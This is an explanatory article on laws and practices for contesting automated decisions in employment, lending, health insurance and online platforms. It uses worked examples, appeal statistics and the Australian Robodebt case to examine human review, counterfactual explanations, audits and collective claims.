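California's privacy regulator has written rules for automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. From 1 January 2027, a company must tell people before it uses an automated system for these decisions, and must either let them opt out and use another process or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes an exception for systems that only assess someone's ability to perform in a job or course, provided the systems work and don't unlawfully discriminate.

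The company chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal, so someone who objects to machine judgement in principle may have to go through it first and appeal afterwards. The rules also exempt many small companies, because they cover only businesses with at least about $28 million in annual revenue, data on 100,000 or more people or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's law has no such threshold.

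Human involvement takes a decision outside the Californian rules only if the person knows how to interpret and use the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

In China and South Korea, the right belongs to the individual. Under China's 2021 personal information law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on her rights and interests, and can refuse to have such a decision made solely by a machine. South Korea introduced a similar right in March 2024. If a person refuses a fully automated decision that significantly affects her, the company must normally drop it or have a human redo it. But the right to refuse doesn't apply when the decision rests on consent, a law or a contract, so in many everyday cases she is left with a right to an explanation.

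### One dismissal under four laws

Suppose a delivery company employs a courier. In autumn 2027 its software blames her for 14 late deliveries in a month and recommends dismissing her. A manager looks at the screen for 40 seconds and clicks "confirm". She had started each delivery late because a restaurant had been marking orders as ready long before they were.

| Where she works | Before the dismissal | Afterwards | If the company refuses |
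|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (Platform Work Directive) | A human must take the decision | Written reasons, and a reply to a review request within two weeks | She can go to court or complain to an authority |
| Britain (Articles 22A to 22D) | No human needed | Information, a chance to put her case, human intervention and a way to contest, if the 40 seconds weren't meaningful | She can go to court or complain to the data protection regulator |
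| California (SB 947) | A human must corroborate the result | Notice, a contact person and, on request, a description of her data | The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can act |
| Colorado | A general notice about the system | An account of the system's role, correction of false data, and human review where commercially reasonable | Only the attorney general can act |

Her position is strongest in Italy, where the right to a review doesn't depend on how carefully the manager looked. She can explain about the restaurant, and the company has to answer her in writing. But the directive doesn't guarantee she gets her job back, because the company only has to correct the decision if it violated her rights.

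In Britain, her safeguards depend almost entirely on whether the manager's 40 seconds count as meaningful involvement. A court would probably find them too short, in which case the dismissal would count as automated and she would have all four safeguards. If the manager had spent 20 minutes studying the same misleading records, he might have reached the same wrong conclusion, and she would have lost the safeguards. She could still claim unfair dismissal if she qualified under employment law.

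The Californian manager probably broke the law, because he corroborated nothing when he clicked "confirm". He could have complied by opening the delivery log and checking the count of 14. The courier can see what data the system used about her, which might lead her to the restaurant's mistake, but SB 947 gives her no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. She may also be entitled to the opt-out or appeal under California's privacy rules if the company is large enough to be covered and the manager fails the rules' three tests.

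In Colorado she can ask the company to correct the pickup times, since they are facts about her work. She can't demand that it correct the performance score, because the law excludes scores, predictions and opinions. The corrected times help her only if somebody then reconsiders the decision, and the company might say that a review isn't commercially reasonable for a job with high turnover.

If she were self-employed, the directive and the British articles would still protect her, but Colorado's employment rules cover only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. SB 947 defines "employ" broadly, as engaging, suffering or permitting someone to work, so a freelance courier could try to rely on it. The company could cite the removal of "deactivation" from the main rule against her.

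The AI Act would add little for the Italian courier even after December 2027, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. It would do more for warehouse or office workers, whom the directive doesn't cover.

### What stops a nominal sign-off

Critics object that rules like these give companies a reason to hire someone to click "confirm". Paying the manager for 40 seconds per dismissal may protect the company from much larger obligations. Human reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes even when they try to catch them, so a company could gain this protection without improving any decision. How much protection it gains depends on what each law counts as an automated decision.

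| Law | What brings a decision under it | Effect of a nominal sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Use of a high-risk system | The decision stays covered, but nobody has to look at each case |
| Platform Work Directive | A system took or supported the decision | The worker keeps her explanation and review |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | The safeguards still apply if she can show that the sign-off was empty |
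| California privacy rules | The system replaces human decision-making | The reviewer fails the three tests, so the rules apply |
| SB 947 | The employer relied solely or primarily on a system | The employer has to prove corroboration, perhaps from the same data |
| Colorado | The system materially influenced the decision | The decision stays covered |
| Quebec, Brazil, China, South Korea | The decision was exclusively or solely automated | The company can argue that it is outside the law |

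Laws that also cover decisions a machine only supported give companies the least reason to pretend that a human decided. If a courier has a right to review even when a manager took part, the company gains nothing by adding a manager who doesn't assess the decision. Laws that apply only when no human was involved have to define meaningful involvement, and someone then has to investigate whether it occurred.

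Colorado's draft rules address this problem of proof. In October 2026 the state's law department proposed to presume that a system materially influenced a decision if the system's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the output was consistent with the outcome. The company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

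The US Chamber of Commerce opposes the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the draft "conflates correlation with causation". The Chamber argues that a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the machine for her own reasons would trigger the presumption, so companies would have less incentive to pay for careful review. It would instead judge the review by the reviewer's authority, her understanding and whether she examined the evidence independently. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

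The Chamber is right that agreement alone doesn't show copying. But the presumption only brings a decision under the law and doesn't mean the company broke it. If the state wrongly presumes influence, the company has to send a letter and perhaps carry out a review, whereas wrongly presuming independence denies both to someone whom a machine in effect refused. A company could rebut the presumption more easily if its reviewers recorded their own assessment before seeing the output. The attorney general has to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

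The Platform Work Directive also addresses the pressure on reviewers to agree with automated decisions. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding a decision. Reviewers who expect trouble for overriding the software will probably confirm its decisions, no matter how much training and formal authority they have.

None of these laws expressly requires a company to measure how often its reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. The directive comes closest by requiring an evaluation every two years, but this covers how automated decisions affect workers. A platform could complete it without testing whether the managers who approve dismissals would notice a restaurant's false timestamps.

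## How a decision is contested, from notice to remedy

A right to a review helps only the people who find out about it and manage to use it. Suppose a woman in Spain applies online for a €10,000 loan, and the bank's software refuses her within a minute. Her credit file still lists a car loan that she paid off in April, so the software counts €675 a month in debt repayments instead of the €475 she now pays. Nobody at the bank knows that the refusal is a mistake.

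According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), a bank that makes a decision about a customer must tell her the decision, tell her that she can contest it, explain it, and give her a way to start a review. A failure at any of these steps can stop her from contesting the decision.

### From the refusal to the reply

An applicant who is refused credit first has to learn that a machine was involved, and a letter that only regrets the bank can't offer her credit wouldn't tell her. *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions* (Svetlichnaya, 2025) explains that under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, the lender must tell her that it assessed her automatically, that she can have a human review, and how to contest the decision. The European Commission had proposed an express right to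 contest the assessment, but the final text instead gives her a right to "request a review", which could let a bank look again without answering her arguments.

Next she needs reasons she can check. The CJEU's 2025 ruling entitles her to an explanation of how the bank used her data, but "your debts are high relative to your income" sounds plausible until she sees the €675 figure. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) treats a reason she can't check as a different failure from no reason at all, because she understands the decision but can't test it. She can request her data under the GDPR, but the bank normally has a month to answer, and by then she may have lost the flat she wanted the money for.

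Filing can fail for practical reasons. If the bank's complaint form accepts at most 500 characters and no attachments, she can't send the car lender's letter confirming that she has repaid the loan. If the bank bought its data from a credit agency, it may tell her to complain there, and the agency may reply that it doesn't make lending decisions.

Someone who can change the result then has to hear the applicant's case. According to Svetlichnaya, the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for such a reviewer when it commented on the draft lending rules, but never defined the authority or capability the reviewer would need. An employee who is only allowed to rerun the software on the same file will get the same refusal, and even one with more freedom may defer to its decision.

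A reply such as "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands" doesn't show whether anyone read her letter. If the reply listed the debts the reviewer had counted, she would know what to take to a regulator or a court.

Finally, winning the challenge may not correct the error. The bank could approve her loan but leave the old entry in her file, and the next lender might then refuse her. Other customers of the same car lender may have outdated entries too. Abiri argues that a remedy should repair both the outcome and the rule that produced it. Here that would mean granting the loan and finding out why the agency never recorded the repayment.

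### What "€3,000 more income" tells her

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 30% of income. She earns €24,000 a year, or €2,000 a month, so the recorded repayments of €675 a month are 33.75% of her income. The bank writes that she would have been approved with €3,000 more income a year. This is correct, because she would then earn €2,250 a month, and €675 is exactly 30% of that. Researchers call such a statement a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result.

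She can use the bank's statement to reapply. She might take extra shifts for a year and get the loan next time. But she doesn't need the extra income, because her true repayments are 23.75% of her income and the bank should have approved her already. The statement would be just as true for someone with the same recorded figures and no mistake in her file, and nothing in it would lead her to the old car loan.

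*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contesting. Recourse means changing a future decision, usually on the assumption that the first one was sound, while contesting means changing a past decision because something was wrong with it. The paper gives the similar case of a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio. Our applicant would have spotted the error at once if she had read a different counterfactual, that she needed repayments of €600 or less, because she would have known that she already qualified.

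Both counterfactuals are true, and the bank chooses which one to send. Its interests differ from hers, because a customer who discovers an error may demand compensation. The counterfactuals most useful for reapplying tend to be useless for proving discrimination. Advice about reapplying should cover things she can change, such as savings, while evidence of discrimination concerns things she mostly can't, such as her sex or ethnic origin. Huang and Grote add that a model might refuse a black woman, and still refuse her if she were a white woman or a black man, but approve her if she were a white man. Someone checking for this has to test combinations as well as single features, which makes seven possibilities for three features and 1,023 for ten.

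For plain data errors, Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing applicants the record and asking them to confirm it. This would have caught the car loan error before the software made any decision, and a bank could do it cheaply on the application form.

For other errors, they would let applicants ask the system their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to look for. Stewart proposes a similar right. If the applicant could enter €475 and see an approval, she would have strong evidence without learning the bank's formula. The bank would have to limit the number of questions, since someone who asked thousands could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. An applicant limited to five questions, for example, would need good advice on which ones to ask.

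### Enough to start a review, enough to win one

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, in which case the bank should start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Our applicant's statement that she repaid the loan in April, with the account number, should trigger a review. The car lender's letter, together with a new calculation that puts her below 30%, should overturn the refusal.

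Huang and Grote define contestability by the lower standard, which seems right. The person usually has little information at the start and gets more through the review. If the bank demanded full proof before opening her file, she would have to win her case before anyone examined it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what could meet the higher standard. They prove that even when an explanation from a common method contradicts sound common sense, it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. Suppose an explanation shows that a rejected loan applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a bigger loan. The model probably handles cases like hers badly, but its decision to refuse her may still be correct.

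They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the bank's own standards:

- **Wrong data.** She shows that the true figure is €475, and the same model approves her with it. To resist, the bank would have to doubt its own model.
- **Facts the system never considered.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce her drafts and notes. A loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job.
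- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other choices would have produced models that are just as accurate overall but judge some individuals differently.

To illustrate the last kind, suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 40 of them would approve her. If she deserves a refusal, those 40 are wrong, and if she deserves an approval, the other 60 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. But this doesn't mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because the 60 models that refuse her could all be right. Such disagreement is an excellent reason to review the decision but a weaker reason to reverse it, and only the bank can produce evidence of the disagreement.

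Access to evidence seems to matter a great deal in court. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. The real effect is probably much smaller, because Stewart acknowledges that strong cases are more likely to reach court with evidence, and a single researcher classified all the cases, counting plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims. Plaintiffs with full access still lost six cases against online platforms, because American law shields platforms from liability.

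### Kaminski and Urban's four models

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) describes four models of how laws can organise contesting. The models differ in whether the law spells out the procedure in advance or leaves it to whoever applies the law, and in whether the law provides only a procedure or also the grounds on which a person is entitled to win. The paper illustrates them with four existing systems.

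| | Detailed procedure | Open procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | American copyright takedowns | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions |
| Procedure and grounds | American credit card disputes | Europe's "right to be forgotten" |

If a website removes a person's video after a copyright complaint, American law specifies what their objection must contain and how soon the site must normally restore the video unless the complainant sues. Under the GDPR, people may contest an automated decision, but apart from a general one-month deadline for answering requests, the company largely designs the process. Under the right to be forgotten, people can ask a search engine to stop linking their name to outdated or irrelevant pages. This gives them grounds on which a request can succeed, but the search engine works out the process for handling it.

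Credit card holders have the strongest position. The Fair Credit Billing Act lists what counts as a billing error, gives the customer 60 days to report one, and requires the card company to resolve the dispute within 90 days. The company can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. This last protection doesn't transfer well to loan applications, because suspending a refusal doesn't give the applicant a loan.

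People can abuse detailed rules, for instance by sending false copyright complaints to take down a rival's work, and legislators can't list every good reason for reversing a refusal. For loans, the best arrangement is probably a short list of errors, such as counting a repaid debt as still owed, that a bank must correct by a fixed date, plus a general right to raise anything else. Our applicant could then point to the list, and people with unusual circumstances could still be heard.

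### Contestability by design

A bank that adds a complaints address after building its system may be unable to reconstruct why the system refused someone. The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 that developers should design systems from the start so that people can effectively seek human intervention. He also wanted people to be able to dispute the design before it harms anyone. Future applicants could ask, for example, why the bank trusts a credit agency's entries without checking their dates.

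Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the research and drew out five features of a contestable system. At our applicant's bank, they might look like this:

| Feature | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second system checks refusals and flags disagreements for a person |
| Interactive control | Staff can correct an entry or add context before the decision takes effect |
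| Explanations | The bank keeps the data, rules and model version behind each refusal |
| Requests for human review | She can send documents and discuss the case with someone who can change the result |
| Tools for outside scrutiny | Researchers and regulators can see how the system performs overall |

Alfrink and colleagues add six practices, from assessing possible harm before development to monitoring the system afterwards and letting outsiders oversee it. One of the most valuable is treating appeals as information about the system. If 30 people in a month complain about repaid car loans, someone should look for a fault in the data feed.

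Alfrink and colleagues drew the framework from published research and present it as a starting point for testing. A bank could install all five features and still pay its staff by the number of complaints they close. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers have concentrated on technical features and should look more closely at how organisations treat criticism.

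### Appeals against health insurers

Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled Americans, publish unusually good figures on appeals. Doctors often need the insurer's approval before treating a patient. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

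About 470,000 denials were appealed and about 380,000 of those were reversed, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the first request, because the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal, but in either case the patient waited for treatment.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans on the federal insurance marketplace. These figures cover only non-urgent requests to large insurers, so the drop from 80.7% may not be a real change. The Medicare Advantage rate may be higher than the other two because when an insurer rejects an appeal there, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.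 Government inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to review requests more carefully the first time. If they are right, automatic outside review could also help loan applicants, since it requires nothing more from them.

Insurers use AI to process some requests, but KFF's totals don't separate the denials in which software played a part from those that people made alone.

### Appeals against online platforms

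The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or make content less visible. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that in two years users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the number of reversals at almost 50 million.

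The reversal rate depends on the period and on what one counts. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms that disclosed their results reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports that it approved 43% of appeals. Excluding the 19% of appeals that were duplicates, the rate is 52%.

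Automation plays a larger part here than in the insurance figures, because platforms use software to find and remove a lot of content. They must tell users when they have done so. The 165 million cases also include decisions by human moderators, so 30% isn't an error rate for AI. The Act forbids platforms from deciding complaints about these decisions by automated means alone.

A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Courthouse News reported that it received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, of which over 12,000 qualified for review. It disagreed with the platform in 70% of the more than 1,400 cases where a platform had refused to remove reported hate speech. The complainants in those cases wanted someone else's post removed,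 so a decision in their favour went against the person who wrote it. Dispute bodies' decisions aren't binding, and a user can win without getting her account back.

### Why a high success rate can hide most errors

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the 500 people who contest, 300 win, all of them wrongly refused. So 60% of the challenges succeed, but 700 of the 1,000 errors, or 70%, still stand.

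A critic might conclude from the success rate that most refusals are wrong, when only 10% are. The bank might answer that it had to reverse only 3% of its refusals. The success rate and the 3% are both correct, but neither shows how many errors remain.

The success rate can rise as the process gets worse. If the bank makes its form so tedious that only the 100 people with the clearest proof persist, and 95 of them win, the rate rises to 95% while 905 errors go uncorrected.

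The 80.7% from Medicare Advantage appeals can't be applied to the 3.6 million denials that weren't appealed, because doctors presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. Applying it would suggest 2.9 million mistaken denials, but the real number could be far lower and can't be calculated from the appeal figures.

The bank could find out by checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. If the 200 unsuccessful challengers were all correctly refused, the remaining 700 errors are among the 9,500 people who did not contest. A sample of 400 would then contain about 30 errors, enough to show the bank that it has a serious problem that its complaints department never sees.

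### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it often spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. She correctly reported no income while she was on benefits. Averaging her annual income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so she appears to have hidden earnings the whole time she was claiming.

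The government then asked people like her to explain the difference. If she couldn't, it used the average to calculate a debt. She might have to find payslips from years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had closed. Officials had previously done much more of this checking themselves. The software only had to do division, which doesn't require advanced AI. The worst feature of the scheme was that the government treated an unproven guess as a debt until the person disproved it.

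Some people contested their debts and won. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal these rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so the scheme continued for everyone else. It ended only after the government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful.

In the class action that followed, the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation, an average of about A$260 per person. In 2025, after a royal commission exposed what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

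Whoever claims that someone owes money should have to prove it, even when the claim rests on a computer's estimate. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* likewise places the burden of proof on the organisation that operates the AI. A loan is somewhat different, because nobody is entitled to one and the bank may reasonably ask for evidence of income. But the bank should still have to show where a disputed entry came from, since the applicant often can't.

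### Appeals, audits and collective claims

The main weakness of individual appeals, as Robodebt's tribunal cases show, is that a win may help only the winner. But Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that one challenge can uncover an error that affects many people. Suppose 400 of the bank's 1,000 wrong refusals, including our applicant's, come from repaid loans that the agency failed to remove. If she wins and the bank changes only her file, 399 of those errors remain, but the bank could correct them all by searching its other refusals for the same fault.

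Audits can find errors affecting people who never complain. An auditor can check a random sample, compare error rates between groups and test the system before the bank uses it. But she may see only the bank's records. If the credit file wrongly lists the car loan as unpaid, she has no reason to doubt it unless she checks with the lender. The applicant noticed the error because she knew she had repaid the loan.

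Collective claims suit errors that are too small or too hidden for one person to pursue. If a wrongful fee costs each of 50,000 customers €40, hardly anyone will hire a lawyer, but together they have lost €2 million. EU law now lets qualified organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers. *Opportunities and difficulties for strategic litigation to advance digital rights* welcomes this but warns that extra conditions on who may sue and which claims courts will hear could make some of these actions unusable. Collective claims are also slow, and our applicant, who needs her loan this month, can't wait several years for a settlement.

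Alfrink and colleagues suggest that publishing appeal cases would link individual and collective action, because people could compare their treatment and find others with the same problem. Publishing the first tribunal rulings on Robodebt might have ended the scheme sooner, because later claimants could have cited them.

If a regulator could impose only one duty on the bank, regular audits with independent checks of the data would probably correct the most errors. But audits work best on common faults, so someone with an urgent or unusual case would still need a way to appeal. The cheapest improvement is to require the bank to look for similar cases whenever someone wins an appeal.

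### AI tools that file or decide appeals

Software can now draft appeals for people contesting a decision. Fight Health Insurance, created by the engineer Holden Karau, does this for insurers' denials. Such tools could help with the selection problem, since many people fail to appeal simply because they don't know how. But companies can also exaggerate what their tools do. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after America's Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its service matched a human lawyer's work.

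People appeal more when appealing is easier. Suppose a drafting tool raises the number of challenges at the bank from 500 to 3,000, including challenges from 800 of the 1,000 people the bank wrongly refused. If a proper review takes an hour, the bank needs 3,000 hours instead of 500. With the same staff, each case gets ten minutes. Reviewers would see many more of the bank's errors but would find each one harder to recognise.

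The bank would then be tempted to let software decide the appeals as well. Sarra objects that contesting a decision requires an exchange of arguments about the particular case, and that a machine can't take part in one. His objection is strong when the person disputes whether a rule is fair or should apply to her, but weaker when she says that she repaid a loan in April, which a program could confirm with the lender in seconds.

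A sensible compromise would let software grant appeals but not reject them. It could approve everyone whose corrected data meet the bank's criteria and send the others to a person. If the software settled 500 of the 3,000 challenges, the same staff would have 12 minutes instead of ten for each of the remaining 2,500, so the bank would still need more reviewers. The bank would have to check some approvals, because people might submit forged letters. The software would also need to check new evidence with its source, since a second system that read only the old credit file would find the same €675 and refuse her again.
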